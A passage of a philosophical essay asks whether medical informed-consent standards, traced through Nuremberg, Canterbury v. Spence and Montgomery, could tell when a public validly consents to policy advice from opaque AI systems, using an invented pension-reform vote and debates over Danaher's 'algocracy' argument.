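# Medical informed consent as a model for public consent to AI policy advice

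## What a patient's consent requires, and what it would mean for a public to give it

Informed consent is the rule that a doctor or researcher needs a person's permission before treating or experimenting on them. The permission counts only if the person was able to decide, knew what they were agreeing to and chose freely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the rule came to dominate clinical practice during the twentieth century, replacing an older practice in which patients trusted their doctors to decide. Most patients cannot check the science behind a treatment, so judges and bioethicists have argued for about fifty years over how much a person has to know for their consent to count.

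Voters could be in a similar position. Governments have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) in the analysis behind policy, and some AI systems are opaque, meaning that lay people, and sometimes anyone at all, cannot follow how the system gets from its data to its output. If a government asked its citizens to vote on a policy that such a system had recommended, they would be deciding on advice they could not evaluate, and a majority for "yes" might not amount to consent. Medicine has standards for a patient in roughly that situation, but it is unclear whether they fit a whole public.

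### The elements of consent

Bioethicists usually break informed consent into five elements.

Capacity is the ability to make the decision in question. An unconscious patient lacks it, so doctors rely on instructions she left earlier or on someone entitled to speak for her. Disclosure is what the adviser tells the person before the decision, and understanding is how much of it the person grasps. A person can understand much less than she was told. For example, many people who join drug trials are told that some participants will receive a placebo but don't realize that they might be among them.

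Voluntariness means freedom from control by others. Most philosophers define coercion as threatening someone with a serious loss, relative to what she has or ought to have, if she refuses. Having no good alternative is different from being coerced. In the Stanford entry's example, a very sick rich person's only hope is a drug with nasty side effects. She has little choice about taking it, but hardly anyone would call her consent involuntary.

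Finally, authorisation is the act of giving permission. In medicine, a patient who privately agrees must still express it by signing, speaking, or at least holding out an arm for the needle. The permission covers only the act the doctor described, so a man who agrees to an examination for testicular cancer has not agreed to surgery.

When all of this is in place, the consent is valid, meaning it makes permissible what would otherwise wrong the person. Without valid consent, a substantial intervention on a capable adult is normally wrong, even if the doctors are right about the medicine.

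### From Nuremberg to Montgomery

The Hippocratic writings advised physicians to tell patients nothing about their condition, because many had got worse on hearing about it. The first major break with that tradition came in research. In December 1946 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg began trying 23 people, 20 of them physicians, for murder and torture in medical experiments on concentration-camp prisoners. It convicted 16 and sentenced seven to death. The defence argued that Americans had also run dangerous malaria experiments on prisoners. Under cross-examination, the physiologist Andrew Ivy, an expert witness for the prosecution, conceded that no written principles of research had existed in the United States or elsewhere before December 1946.

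The Nuremberg judges issued ten principles in August 1947, now known as the Nuremberg Code. *Fifty Years Later* (Shuster, 1997) traces them to the arguments of the trial. The first begins, "The voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential." All five elements of informed consent appear under it in some form, including "sufficient knowledge and comprehension" of what the experiment involves. Whoever runs the experiment must personally ensure the quality of the consent and may not delegate that duty. The ninth principle allows a subject to end the experiment. No nation has adopted the whole Code as law, but the 1966 United Nations covenant on civil and political rights includes the requirement of consent.

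Consent requirements for ordinary treatment came later, largely through lawsuits. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the federal appeals court in Washington heard the case of a nineteen-year-old FBI clerk-typist who had pain between his shoulder blades. His surgeon, William Spence, recommended a laminectomy, the removal of part of a vertebra. When the patient's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence replied "not anymore than any other operation". The day after the surgery, the patient fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he was paralysed from the waist down. Spence testified that paralysis could follow about 1% of laminectomies even without a fall. He had not disclosed the risk because doing so might frighten patients away from surgery they needed, or upset them enough to make the result worse.

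Most American courts at the time would have asked whether other doctors customarily mentioned such a risk. The D.C. Circuit refused because the judges doubted that any real custom existed and feared that courts would mistake the absence of a custom for a custom of silence. They also thought that the choice between the treatment and its risks belongs to the patient, and that letting doctors determine what patients hear would hand that choice back to doctors. Instead, they required doctors to disclose material risks, meaning those that a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider significant when deciding. The same test applies to the alternatives and to what will probably happen if the patient does nothing. The test remained in place after Canterbury's own case failed. He won a new trial, but the second jury found against him, according to AORN's *Inspiration of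 Informed Consent Dead at 78*, an obituary from an association of operating-room nurses.

British law did not make the same change until 2015. Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, was expecting a large baby. Diabetic mothers have a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders stick in the pelvis after the head has emerged. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, did not mention this risk. McLellan thought grave harm to the baby was very unlikely, and she believed that women who were told of the risk would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was not in their interest. During the birth the baby's shoulders stuck and the umbilical cord was blocked for up to twelve minutes. Montgomery's son has cerebral palsy.

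The Scottish courts rejected the claim under the *Bolam* test, which holds that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what she did. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court dropped that test for questions of disclosure. It reasoned that although judging how risky an operation is takes medical expertise, whether the patient should be told about the risk is a matter of the patient's rights.

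The courts disagreed partly about which risk mattered. The Scottish judges had considered the chance of a severe injury to the baby, which was about 0.2% for damage to the nerves of the arm once the shoulders had stuck and under 0.1% for brain damage or death. The UK Supreme Court considered the 9–10% chance that the shoulders would stick, an emergency that is frightening and dangerous for the mother even if the baby is unharmed. It added that percentages alone cannot settle whether a risk is material, because that also depends on how the harm would affect the particular patient's life and what alternatives she has. A doctor does not fulfil the duty to inform by overwhelming the patient with technical detail that she could not reasonably be expected to understand.

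### Three standards of disclosure

This history produced three legal standards for what a doctor must tell a patient. The professional standard requires whatever doctors conventionally tell patients. The reasonable-person standard requires whatever a reasonable patient would find significant. The individual standard requires whatever the particular patient would find significant, even if others might think her aims and worries odd.

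The 1992 Australian case *Rogers v Whitaker*, on which the British judges drew, helps to distinguish the three standards. A woman who was already blind in one eye faced an operation that carried a risk of blindness in the other, and she had asked anxiously about risks. If surgeons did not customarily mention this risk, the professional standard would let her surgeon stay silent. The reasonable-person standard would require him to disclose it, because anyone with one working eye would want to know about a threat to it. In an invented variation, the operation might also leave the eye slightly red, which nearly every patient would not mind but this woman could not bear. Only the individual standard would require the surgeon to mention the redness.

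The Washington judges conceded that the individual standard serves the patient best, but they declined to adopt it because doctors would have to guess what each patient had in mind. The British judges, following the Australian ones, found a compromise. A doctor must disclose what a reasonable person in the patient's position would think significant, and also anything the doctor knows, or ought to know, that this particular patient would think significant.

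### What consent is for

The standards settle what an adviser must say. How much the listener must understand depends on the purpose of consent, which philosophers dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy examines seven purposes and finds difficulties with each. Five of them have a plausible counterpart in politics.

The simplest reason to require consent is that it protects patients. They care more about their own good than their doctors do and usually know it better, so their agreement is a check on careless or overconfident medicine. For this, a patient needs to understand enough to notice when a treatment would go against her interests, and patients often don't. The encyclopedia's example is research on anonymised health records, where the main danger is a breach of data security. Few patients could judge that risk, so asking them would do little to protect them. The entry instead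 recommends legal and technical safeguards, with a democratic decision on whatever risk remains. A democratic decision does not solve the problem when it rests on an analysis that voters cannot judge.

Autonomy, the idea that people should govern their own lives, became the leading justification for informed consent in the 1970s, above all through the work of the philosophers Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. It requires more understanding than any other justification, since someone who doesn't understand what she is agreeing to is hardly governing herself. But autonomy does not explain everything that doctors owe their patients. A patient's refusal seems to bind doctors even when he understands much less than consent would require. For example, a man might refuse a safe and useful operation because of a simple factual mistake, with no time left to correct him. His refusal is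 not an informed choice, but surgeons still may not operate on him by force.

Others see consent mainly as a barrier against abuses such as assault, deceit, coercion and exploitation. On this view, the adviser's honesty matters most. Nobody has defrauded a patient who ignored a clear and truthful explanation. The view accounts less well for the common belief that a doctor who finds that her patient has misunderstood a serious risk should explain it again, even though no one has abused the patient.

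A fourth purpose of consent is to maintain trust. People will keep seeing doctors and volunteering for trials only if they expect doctors and researchers not to lie to them or force anything on them. They may not need to understand every risk to have that trust, and it could be enough that they can get the information whenever they suspect something is wrong. But trust doesn't seem to fully explain why consent matters, because forced treatment seems wrong even if the public could never find out about it.

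Non-domination, the last of the five, is the idea that nobody should live under another person's arbitrary control. It depends on the power to refuse and to withdraw, which a patient can have while knowing very little pharmacology. It leaves unclear why doctors should still have to ask for consent if they were supervised so closely that they could never abuse their position.

The two remaining purposes, self-ownership and personal integrity, are based on a person's special claim over her own body, so they apply less easily to a vote on, say, taxes or pensions.

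A theorist who wants consent in order to protect autonomy will require a good deal of understanding, while one who wants it in order to prevent fraud will accept fair disclosure and limited understanding. Whether patients or voters understand enough to consent therefore depends heavily on the purpose chosen, as well as on what they know.

### Plato's physician

The first famous comparison of citizens to patients was an argument against democracy. In the *Republic*, Plato argued that just as a sick man must go to a physician, people who need governing must go to someone able to govern. On this view, people should no more vote on a policy than on a diagnosis. A character in his *Laws* also mocks doctors who stop to explain, saying that the patient "does not want to be made a doctor, but to get well".

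A common modern reply relies on a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If each voter is more likely than not to pick the better of two options, and voters judge independently, then a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its advantage grows with the number of voters. The majority among three voters who are each right 60% of the time is right 64.8% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right just 35.2% of the time. The reply therefore holds only where voters have some competence on the question and judge it independently, and people who all take their view from one official summary of an opaque analysis may lack both competence and independence.

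Medicine rejects Plato's view that experts should rule, and it does so without appealing to the wisdom of crowds. A single patient with no expertise can veto what a team of specialists recommends. If that is defensible, it cannot be because she is likely to be right about the medicine, which makes the medical case relevant to a public that knows as little about policy. Manson and O'Neill (2012) point out in *Consent* that political theory had the idea long before medicine did. The social contract tradition centres on the claim that freely given consent makes legitimate what would otherwise be unacceptable, particularly the coercive power of governments. Whether a public can consent in the way a patient does remains disputed, because those who vote "no" must also live with the result.

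### Governments and AI analysis today

No government is known to have held a public vote on a policy that an AI system recommended, but officials have used AI to research policy. In Britain, the innovation charity Nesta has built Policy Atlas, an AI tool that finds and summarises policy evidence from around the world. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) describes pilots in which officials used it on live policy questions, 40 of them at the Department of Health and Social Care. One use the paper discusses is scoping policy options, in which officials work out what a government could do about a problem.

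Ukraine's government is testing an AI system that judges government decisions, according to 24 Канал's *Майбутнє без помилок* ("A future without errors"). The system reads each decision and fills in a table that names who stands to gain, whether the state, an industrial group or a particular business. It also rates the effect on citizens and on businesses as positive, neutral or negative. Officials hope that the prime minister and the speaker of parliament will one day receive an AI brief on every bill. They also think a model could propose whole budgets, for example one that delivers 2% growth while maintaining military spending and raising soldiers' pay. For now, the ministry does not fully rely on the results and insists that a human makes the final decision.

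In both countries officials read the output, and neither account records a vote by citizens on it. The public did contribute to a different kind of exercise, Britain's review of its water industry, but only by supplying text. A government tool called Consult sorted more than 50,000 consultation responses into themes in about two hours, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the work (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*).

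Technical tests cannot settle some of the choices that shape such analysis. In *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, Leam (2026) reports that Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle of Cambridge used language models in four different ways to analyse 63 United Nations documents and found no technical criterion for preferring one way over the others. Somebody has to choose, and the choice affects the evidence a government acts on. A citizen who sees only the conclusion would not know that anyone had made a choice.

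### An invented vote on pensions

An invented example helps compare the different views of consent. A country's state pension fund is under strain, and the government has an AI system run many simulations. The system recommends raising the retirement age by 14 months, and projects that this would give the fund an 85% chance of staying solvent to 2060. The government puts the recommendation to a binding ratification vote, in which the public can only accept or reject it. Citizens can read a two-page summary but cannot check the model.

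Disclosure and understanding are the hardest of the five elements to satisfy in a public vote. The other three raise no special difficulty, because the law presumes adult voters capable of deciding, the ballot is secret and nobody threatens them, and marking a ballot paper looks like an act of authorisation, at least for those who vote "yes".

The disclosure required in the two-page summary depends on the standard. Under a professional standard, the summary would contain whatever pension analysts usually publish. But there is hardly a settled custom yet for summarising an AI system's advice, so the worry in *Canterbury* about imaginary customs applies with some force. A reasonable-voter standard would require more. By analogy with what the *Canterbury* judges wanted patients to hear, the summary would have to cover the 15% chance that the fund fails anyway, alternatives such as higher contributions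 or smaller pensions, and what would probably happen if the public votes "no". An individual standard would require the summary to cover what matters to each voter, which no two-page document could do. For a 61-year-old roofer with a bad back, for example, the only figure that matters is the 14 more months he would spend on ladders.

The 85% figure covers only whether the fund stays solvent. A voter may care much more about what would happen to her own pension if it became insolvent. In *Montgomery*, the mother's danger in labour was likewise a separate matter from the small risk of brain damage to the baby. A ministry that left out the 15% because voters might then reject a sensible reform would be using the two doctors' reason for silence, which the UK Supreme Court did not accept from McLellan.

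The analogy is weakest when it comes to understanding. In both lawsuits the doctor knew the risk, could have named it in a sentence, and could have answered a follow-up question. The officials who approve the pension summary may be no more able than the voters to follow how the simulations produced the 85% figure. The Nuremberg judges made the person running the experiment responsible for checking the quality of consent and barred that person from delegating the duty. It is unclear who would have that duty in the pension vote.

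## The view that consent needs substantial understanding

In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) make the best-known case for requiring substantial understanding. They hold that a patient who does not understand what she is agreeing to has not authorised it, even if her doctor explained it well. The same could be true of citizens who vote for an AI system's recommendation without understanding it.

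### Authorising a treatment

In the book's chapter *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, Faden and Beauchamp object to using the five elements of consent as a definition. They think the list reflects the concerns of malpractice law, which is mostly about what the doctor said. A physician who needs an operation may already know all about it and could give informed consent without any disclosure.

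Agreement isn't enough either. A patient may go along with a treatment plan because the doctor told him to, much as a child submits to a spanking from the school principal. Neither has given permission. To authorise a treatment, the patient has to use his right to decide in order to give the doctor a right to act, and he takes on some responsibility for the result.

Faden and Beauchamp define informed consent as autonomous authorisation. A patient gives it when she intentionally authorises a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and without substantial control by others. She must understand both that she is authorising something and what she is authorising. A patient who signs a consent form thinking it is a receipt has not authorised the operation, even if she could describe it perfectly.

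The definition doesn't specify how the proposal came about. Faden and Beauchamp say it makes no difference whether the doctor and patient worked it out together or the doctor did it alone. So on their account, nobody could object to the pension plan merely because an AI system came up with it; the objection would have to be about what voters understand.

### How much understanding is substantial

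In *Respect for Autonomy*, a chapter of their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, Beauchamp and Childress say that complete understanding would be an impossible requirement. An act is either intentional or not, but understanding and freedom from control come in degrees, and people rarely have either in full. They make a similar complaint about philosophers who think an autonomous person must have reflected on her desires and endorsed them. Someone picking up a snack in a supermarket usually hasn't done this, yet almost everyone would call the choice her own.

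The threshold for understanding depends on the decision, so it may differ between choosing surgery and choosing a university. Beauchamp and Childress admit that any threshold may look arbitrary. In their example, a patient who signs a consent form without reading it falls below the threshold. She may have authorised her doctor to do what he thinks best, but she has not authorised the procedure, because she lacks material information about it.

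By this test, the young man in *Canterbury* needed to know roughly what the surgeon would do, how often such operations end in paralysis, and what was likely to happen without surgery. He also had to understand that the risk applied to him. He did not need to know spinal anatomy, the names of the instruments or the chemistry of the anaesthetic.

### From self-rule to the main risks

The word "autonomy" originally described Greek city-states that governed themselves, and Beauchamp and Childress still compare an autonomous person to an independent government that sets its own policies. The argument for substantial understanding starts from this idea of self-rule. A competent adult has a right to decide which treatments she undergoes. To decide, she has to act on her own plan, which includes some idea of what will happen. If she agrees to an operation without knowing that it could paralyse her,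 she has authorised the safe operation she imagined, not the one her doctor is offering. If he goes ahead, he exposes her to a risk that he accepted on her behalf.

Critics can dispute the claim that autonomy requires understanding. *Informed consent autonomy false beliefs and ignorance* argues against the view that ignorance or false belief makes people less autonomous. If autonomy requires only freedom from direction by other people, a patient who has made an honest mistake about her operation is still autonomous. Faden and Beauchamp need a more demanding idea of autonomy, in which a person can fail to govern her own life because she is wrong about what she is doing, even though nobody has interfered.

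The patient who ignores a clear explanation is a problem for this view too, because it seems harsh to blame her doctor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders can say that her autonomy is the reason to explain again, or that she was owed only a real opportunity to decide autonomously. The second reply gives up most of what distinguishes the view, since it lets a patient consent without understanding.

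### Danaher's argument about opaque government

The philosopher John Danaher makes a similar demand of governments. *The Threat of Algocracy* (Danaher, 2016) uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms collect and organise the data behind public decisions, and so limit how people can take part in those decisions, even if humans still have the final say. Danaher focuses on opacity rather than on the worry that governments gather data in secret.

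Danaher argues that legitimate decision-making must allow people to participate in it and comprehend it. He thinks growing reliance on algorithms limits both and therefore threatens legitimacy, which gives a government the right to impose its decisions. He models this on David Estlund's argument against rule by the knowledgeable. Estlund thinks that even if some group reliably made better decisions than everyone else, it would have to justify its rule by reasons that other people could comprehend.

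Danaher illustrates how comprehension can fade with Amazon warehouses in which an algorithm assigns goods to wherever there is shelf space, so very different products end up side by side. The workers know that the purpose is efficiency, but they cannot find their way around without the algorithm's directions. Danaher thinks that citizens need to understand more than this about a government system. He thinks they must be able to scrutinise the factors that make it work, though not in extremely fine detail.

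This middle level resembles substantial understanding, but it is stricter in one respect, since Danaher says that a system's tendency to produce good outcomes is not enough. Patients take some drugs whose workings nobody fully understands. Beauchamp and Childress's three conditions do not clearly rule this out, as long as the patients understand the material risks, which trials can measure without explaining how the drug works. A person could therefore consistently accept the medical standard and reject Danaher's.

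He expects opacity to be hard to remove. Governments and companies have reasons to keep their algorithms secret, machine-learning systems develop rules that their programmers may not be able to explain, and new algorithms are built on older ones written by other teams. But he doesn't recommend getting rid of opaque algorithms. One that catches tax evaders brings in money for public services, and he thinks such gains have to be weighed against the loss of comprehension.

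### Chomanski's reply

A reply in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*, by Chomanski (2022), reconstructs the argument in six steps:

1. Algocracy involves algorithms.
2. Algorithms are opaque.
3. Opacity prevents comprehension and informed participation.
4. Without comprehension and informed participation, a government's decisions cannot be legitimate.
5. So opacity undermines legitimacy.
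6. So algocracy undermines legitimacy.

Chomanski calls step 4 the "strong comprehensibility condition" and thinks it is the only premise open to challenge. He suggests a weaker version, in which a lack of comprehension is some reason to think a decision is less legitimate. A government could then defend the decision by giving good enough reasons for using the algorithm.

He agrees with Danaher that it is not enough for a system to be understandable in principle. He imagines a city council that must consult the public but holds the meeting in a place reachable only by helicopter. Everyone may attend, but few can afford to. Learning to follow an algorithm is costly too, and the poor, whom such systems often target, can least afford it. Most voters also have little reason to make the effort, because a single vote is very unlikely to change the result.

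Chomanski then argues the other side by imagining Queen Oona, a judge whose verdicts depend partly on whether she is hungry and whether her polo team has lost. She hires a sage who gives opinions on guilt but never explains them, and independent auditors find that her verdicts become more accurate. They would be more accurate still if she deferred to the sage whenever the two disagreed. Chomanski thinks people should welcome both changes. He adds that human judges are less transparent than they look. In one study of bail decisions, judges said they had weighed many factors, but they followed the prosecutors' recommendations. He concludes that real voters may have little to lose from algocracy, since they mostly don't know how their governments reach decisions now.

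The strong condition is a poor target for criticism, because Danaher writes of a threat to legitimacy and weighs it against benefits. Chomanski notes that Danaher does not seem to endorse the argument entirely, so the weaker premise is more a clarification than a refutation. The premise that opacity prevents comprehension also deserves more doubt than Chomanski gives it. A voter can understand a pension model's assumptions about birth rates without being able to follow its calculations.

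The story of Queen Oona depends on auditors who can compare many verdicts with the facts, because someone may eventually establish whether a defendant was guilty. Auditors could test a pension model on past decades, but they would have to wait more than thirty years to check its forecast for 2060. Accuracy also does not settle who is entitled to decide. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, give the example of a gifted investor whose friend is careless with money. The investor would manage the friend's finances better, but that does not entitle him to take them over.

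The reply's claim that voters have little to lose only compares their ignorance of the new analysis with their ignorance of the old one. If they understand neither, a defender of substantial understanding can conclude that they consented to neither. Voters may also lose a check on the analysis, even if they know equally little in both cases. When economists produce a forecast by ordinary methods, journalists and opposition parties can ask other economists to examine it. That check becomes weaker if nobody can follow the model.

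Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, makes a different objection to Danaher. He argues that opacity undermines legitimacy only by leading to violations of the public's rights and of obligations owed to the public. Since algorithms do not seem to be bound by such obligations in the relevant sense, he thinks standards made for human rulers apply to them with less force. That would not excuse the government in the pension vote. Ministers chose to rely on the model and would enforce the result, so they would still have whatever obligations they had before.

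### Reasons the public can see

Some democratic theorists instead demand publicity, which requires a public authority to base its decisions on reasons accessible to the people subject to those decisions. Citizens have an interest in being able to see that the government treats them as equals. For example, the police may fine a driver because they measured her speed, but not because she owns a model of sports car whose drivers often speed. Machine-learning systems rely on such statistical similarities. If a system is also opaque, the driver may never find out which similarity counted against her.

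The argument is about courts and agencies that apply the law, so it does not apply directly to a vote that makes law. It does allow an authority to use an opaque system if the decision to introduce it was public and reasoned, and if people can appeal to a body that doesn't rely on such a system. In the pension case, the government would have to explain why it trusted this model with this question, though voters on the losing side would have no close equivalent to an appeal.

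Publicity requires less of the individual than autonomous authorisation does. A government can satisfy it by putting understandable reasons where people can find them. Faden and Beauchamp would also ask whether the voter had understood those reasons.

### What pension voters would have to grasp

Publishing the model in full would not help most voters. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency* (2025), argues that technical disclosure gives citizens both too much information and too little. They must depend on experts to interpret it, and those experts often come from the companies that built the system. She wants governments to focus on justifying the goal they set for a system, how well they trained it to pursue that goal, and how it distributes benefits and burdens across society. She is concerned with holding governments to account, but a reasonable voter would also want to know these things before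 giving permission.

Combined with the medical idea of material information, her proposal suggests roughly this division for the pension vote:

| Subject | What a voter would have to grasp | What she could do without |
|---|---|---|
| The vote | A "yes" majority permits the government to raise the retirement age by 14 months | The legal steps that follow |
| The goal | Someone asked the system to keep the fund solvent, and another goal might have led to other advice | How the programmers expressed that goal in mathematics |
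| The assumptions | The forecast depends on guesses about births, wages and life expectancy over decades | Exact values, unless a small change would reverse the advice |
| The uncertainty | The model gives the fund a 15% chance of failing, and the model itself could be wrong | The number of simulations |
| The effects | Who would work longer, and what would happen to pensions after a "no" vote or a failure of the fund | Projections for every occupation |
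| The opacity | Officials cannot fully trace how the system reached its advice, and only certain checks have been made | The code |

The uncertainty is probably the hardest of these to convey. A voter might read the 85% as the share of her pension that is safe, or as the share of experts who agree. Even a voter who reads it correctly could miss that it is valid only if the assumptions are true. Opacity belongs in the table because it is material. A reasonable patient would want to know if her surgeon could not say why he recommended an operation, and she would then ask how often such recommendations had turned out well. Voters would need to know the same about the model's recommendations.

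Stone and Mittelstadt expect that, even with explanation, part of the public will remain unable or unwilling to understand automated systems well enough for meaningful consent. They think consent can at best legitimize low-risk uses, and a change to everyone's state pension is not low-risk.

It is also unclear how many voters would have to understand. Suppose that 55 of every 100 voters choose "yes" and 45 choose "no", and that 40% on each side understand the facts in the table. Faden and Beauchamp apply the same conditions to authorisation and refusal, so 22 voters have given an autonomous authorisation, 18 have given an informed refusal, and 60 have given neither. A theory designed for one patient at a time gives no rule for deciding whether 22 against 18 amounts to consent by the public, or what to do about the other 60.

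### The cost of the standard

The main difficulty for this view is that much of the consent hospitals now accept would fail its standard. Faden and Beauchamp themselves report a survey that asked Americans what "informed consent" meant to them. One of the most common answers was that patients let the doctor do whatever he thinks necessary or best, and 21% said they had no understanding of the term. Health professionals sometimes spoke of "consenting the patient", meaning getting a signature. If many patients don't know that they are authorising something, and others misunderstand what they are authorising, much of ordinary medicine goes ahead without autonomous authorisation.

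Faden and Beauchamp begin by distinguishing two senses of informed consent: autonomous authorisation, and effective consent, which is whatever satisfies the rules of a hospital or legal system. A person can give one without the other. In their example, a nineteen-year-old named Carol decides, after careful discussion, to give a kidney to her injured twin. She has autonomously authorised the operation, but her consent is not effective because the age of consent for surgery in her state is 21. Conversely, a patient who signs the right form after the right disclosure but understands almost none of it has given effective consent without autonomously authorising the treatment.

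Institutions have good reason to rely on effective consent, since they can monitor what a doctor says more easily than what a patient understands. Defenders of the substantial understanding view can therefore accept that hospitals need workable rules, and treat patients' lack of understanding as a reason to improve those rules. A pension vote could be effective in the same way, since the result would be binding if officials counted the ballots properly and followed electoral law, regardless of what the voters had understood.

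But this explains why the doctor has obeyed the rules without showing that the patient's consent was valid. Another difficulty is that Beauchamp and Childress reject any theory of autonomy that sets an ideal beyond the reach of ordinary competent people. If most patients fall short of substantial understanding, critics can say that it is such an ideal too.

The best reply is that patients could reach the standard if professionals explained things better. Beauchamp and Childress already give doctors a duty not only to disclose information but also to probe for understanding and ensure it. The reply is plausible for a laminectomy, because a surgeon can ask the patient to repeat the risk back. Officials could similarly explain the pension reform's goal and effects, but not how the model reached its 85%. A defender of substantial understanding would have to argue that voters don't need that explanation,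 as patients don't need pharmacology, or accept that the public cannot authorise the plan until someone can explain the figure.

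## The view that fair disclosure and limited understanding are enough

If misunderstanding voids consent, much of modern medical research went ahead without valid consent. In a 2001 survey by Joffe and colleagues of American cancer patients who had joined clinical trials, 29% wrongly agreed that the treatment under study had already been proven the best for their type of cancer, and another 40% were unsure. 64% did not recognise that joining a trial carried risks beyond those of standard care, yet hardly anyone called for such trials to stop.

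Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?*, think this muted reaction may be justified. They also describe a study in which Laura Beskow and Kevin Weinfurt asked a panel of experts which facts people must understand to give valid consent to research on stored tissue samples. The panel agreed on a list, then learned that a third of potential participants misunderstood some of it even after a review and a second test. On several items, more than 30% of the panel were unwilling to exclude people who didn't understand. Some of the experts guessed that what a researcher must disclose might differ from what a participant must understand.

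The experts' reluctance proves little by itself, since people who work in research have reason to hope that their trials are ethical. But several philosophers have argued that the guess is right.

### Earlier answers to the puzzle

Gopal Sreenivasan argued for this view in *The Lancet* in 2003. According to Dougherty's *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, Sreenivasan thinks participants need to understand only what it means to consent and, in basic terms, what they will undergo, such as injections. Researchers should take reasonable steps to explain the rest, but they don't have to ensure that people understand it. He considers trials in which an independent assessment has found that the likely benefits to participants outweigh the risks. Joining such a trial is in a patient's medical interests anyway, so he sees no reason to treat an ignorant "yes" differently from an ignorant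 "no". The argument does not apply to trials that are bad for the participant on balance. It would not apply to a pension reform either, because even a good one leaves some people worse off.

Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer focus on whether the person asking for consent has acted fairly. In *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, Millum and Bromwich (2018) quote Miller and Wertheimer's example of a man who asks to borrow a neighbour's lawn blower. She thinks he said "lawn mower" and agrees, though she would not have lent him the blower. Miller and Wertheimer think he may take the blower, and they care less about whether we call this consent. By the same reasoning, a doctor who has explained an operation fairly and has no reason to doubt the patient's "yes" may go ahead.

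Millum and Bromwich agree that the borrower did nothing wrong, but they think it still matters whether the neighbour's consent was valid. Suppose he had asked to keep the blower and she had agreed. If her consent was valid, she has given the blower away, but if not, she has cause to ask for it back once she discovers the mistake.

Manson and O'Neill treat consent as a way of permitting a limited action that would otherwise breach someone's bodily integrity, liberty or privacy. The patient waives one claim against one person and keeps all the others. They deny that the main point of consent is to exercise autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also attributes to them the argument that trust requires only ready access to information, with no duty to disclose any particular risk. Dougherty, however, counts them among those who think consent requires successful communication about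 risks and alternatives, so they may only partly share the view that fair disclosure and limited understanding are enough.

### Disclosure as protection against control

Millum and Bromwich have worked out this position in the most detail. They argue against the common assumption that doctors have to disclose certain facts because patients have to understand those same facts. They use a pair of cases about a drug with four risks, A, B, C and D.

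In the first case, the researcher knows only about A and B. She tells a volunteer about both and adds that there may be unknown risks. He understands and agrees. In the second case, she also knows about C but tells him exactly what she did in the first. The volunteer's consent seems valid only in the first case, yet he understands the same information both times and is equally able to protect his interests. Millum and Bromwich conclude that the difference lies in what the researcher did.

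They explain it as a matter of control. A volunteer has the right to make this decision himself, and someone who threatens him or chooses which facts he gets to consider takes it away from him. They call the second wrong "fraudulent disclosure", though it doesn't require any wish to cheat. A researcher who hides a risk to spare the volunteer worry can control his decision just as effectively. The doctors in *Canterbury* and *Montgomery* had roughly this motive.

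On this account, the person asking for consent has to disclose a fact if and only if:

1. she knows it;
2. she has reason to think it is relevant to the other person's decision; and
3. she judges that he would reasonably expect her to tell him.

The first condition is there because nobody can steer a decision by withholding what she doesn't know, and the second because withholding an irrelevant fact doesn't affect the decision. The third is there because silence misleads people who expect to be told. Up to a third of people who have a lumbar puncture get a headache from it. Patients expect doctors to mention common and unpleasant effects, so a consent form that leaves out the headache implies there is no such risk.

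Disclosure also has to be usable. Explaining the risks in English to someone who speaks only Spanish controls what he learns as surely as saying nothing does, and explaining them in jargon may do the same. Millum and Bromwich go further, arguing that researchers now know a good deal about which explanations people fail to follow, and risk invalidating consent if they keep using them when better ones are available.

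But withholding a fact does not always void consent. If the volunteer had already heard about risk C from someone else, the researcher's silence was disrespectful but did not control the volunteer's decision.

### What the patient has to understand

The requirement on the patient is much lighter. He has to understand that he is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he is consenting to. If he doesn't understand the first two, he isn't consenting. If a doctor asks to draw blood and the patient says "yes" because he thinks she asked about traffic on the highway, he hasn't given her permission.

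The third item is harder to specify, because any act has many true descriptions. Drawing blood is "doing something to your body", but also the movement of a steel cylinder at a certain speed and angle. Millum and Bromwich choose the right level of detail by asking what consent does. It changes what one person may do to another, so both need to understand that change in the same way. A patient who agrees to a blood test lets a nurse put a thin needle in his arm and take a little blood, but he has not agreed to let her take two pints.

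A patient can lack even this limited understanding. In an example from Millum and Bromwich, Vincent agrees to let a doctor insert a needle into his arm for a muscle biopsy. He pictures an ordinary hypodermic, but the doctor uses a much wider needle, which he would have refused had he seen it. They say that whether Vincent consented depends on what he and the doctor communicated. If he took "needle" to mean any medical needle, he consented, however surprised he was later. If he took it to mean a hypodermic and the doctor meant the wide one, communication failed and he gave no consent.

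Millum and Bromwich do not include risks or purposes among the things a person must understand to consent. A person can lend someone a car for an hour without knowing why the borrower wants it. Volunteers also agree to take experimental drugs whose risks nobody knows yet, and their consent seems valid. Millum and Bromwich infer that consent does not require understanding the risks. But the fact that people can consent without knowing risks that nobody knows doesn't show that they can consent while misunderstanding risks that everyone else involved knows.

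### Miguel's injection

Their main medical example tests this. Miguel has advanced lung cancer and has nearly run out of treatments. His oncologist, Dr Llewellyn, tells him about an early-stage vaccine trial that is very unlikely to help him. She gives him a form that covers the risks and alternatives, talks him through the main points and leaves time for questions. He happily agrees. A week later, after the first injection, she asks whether the risks worry him. The question surprises Miguel, who is sure the vaccine is safe because she is a doctor.

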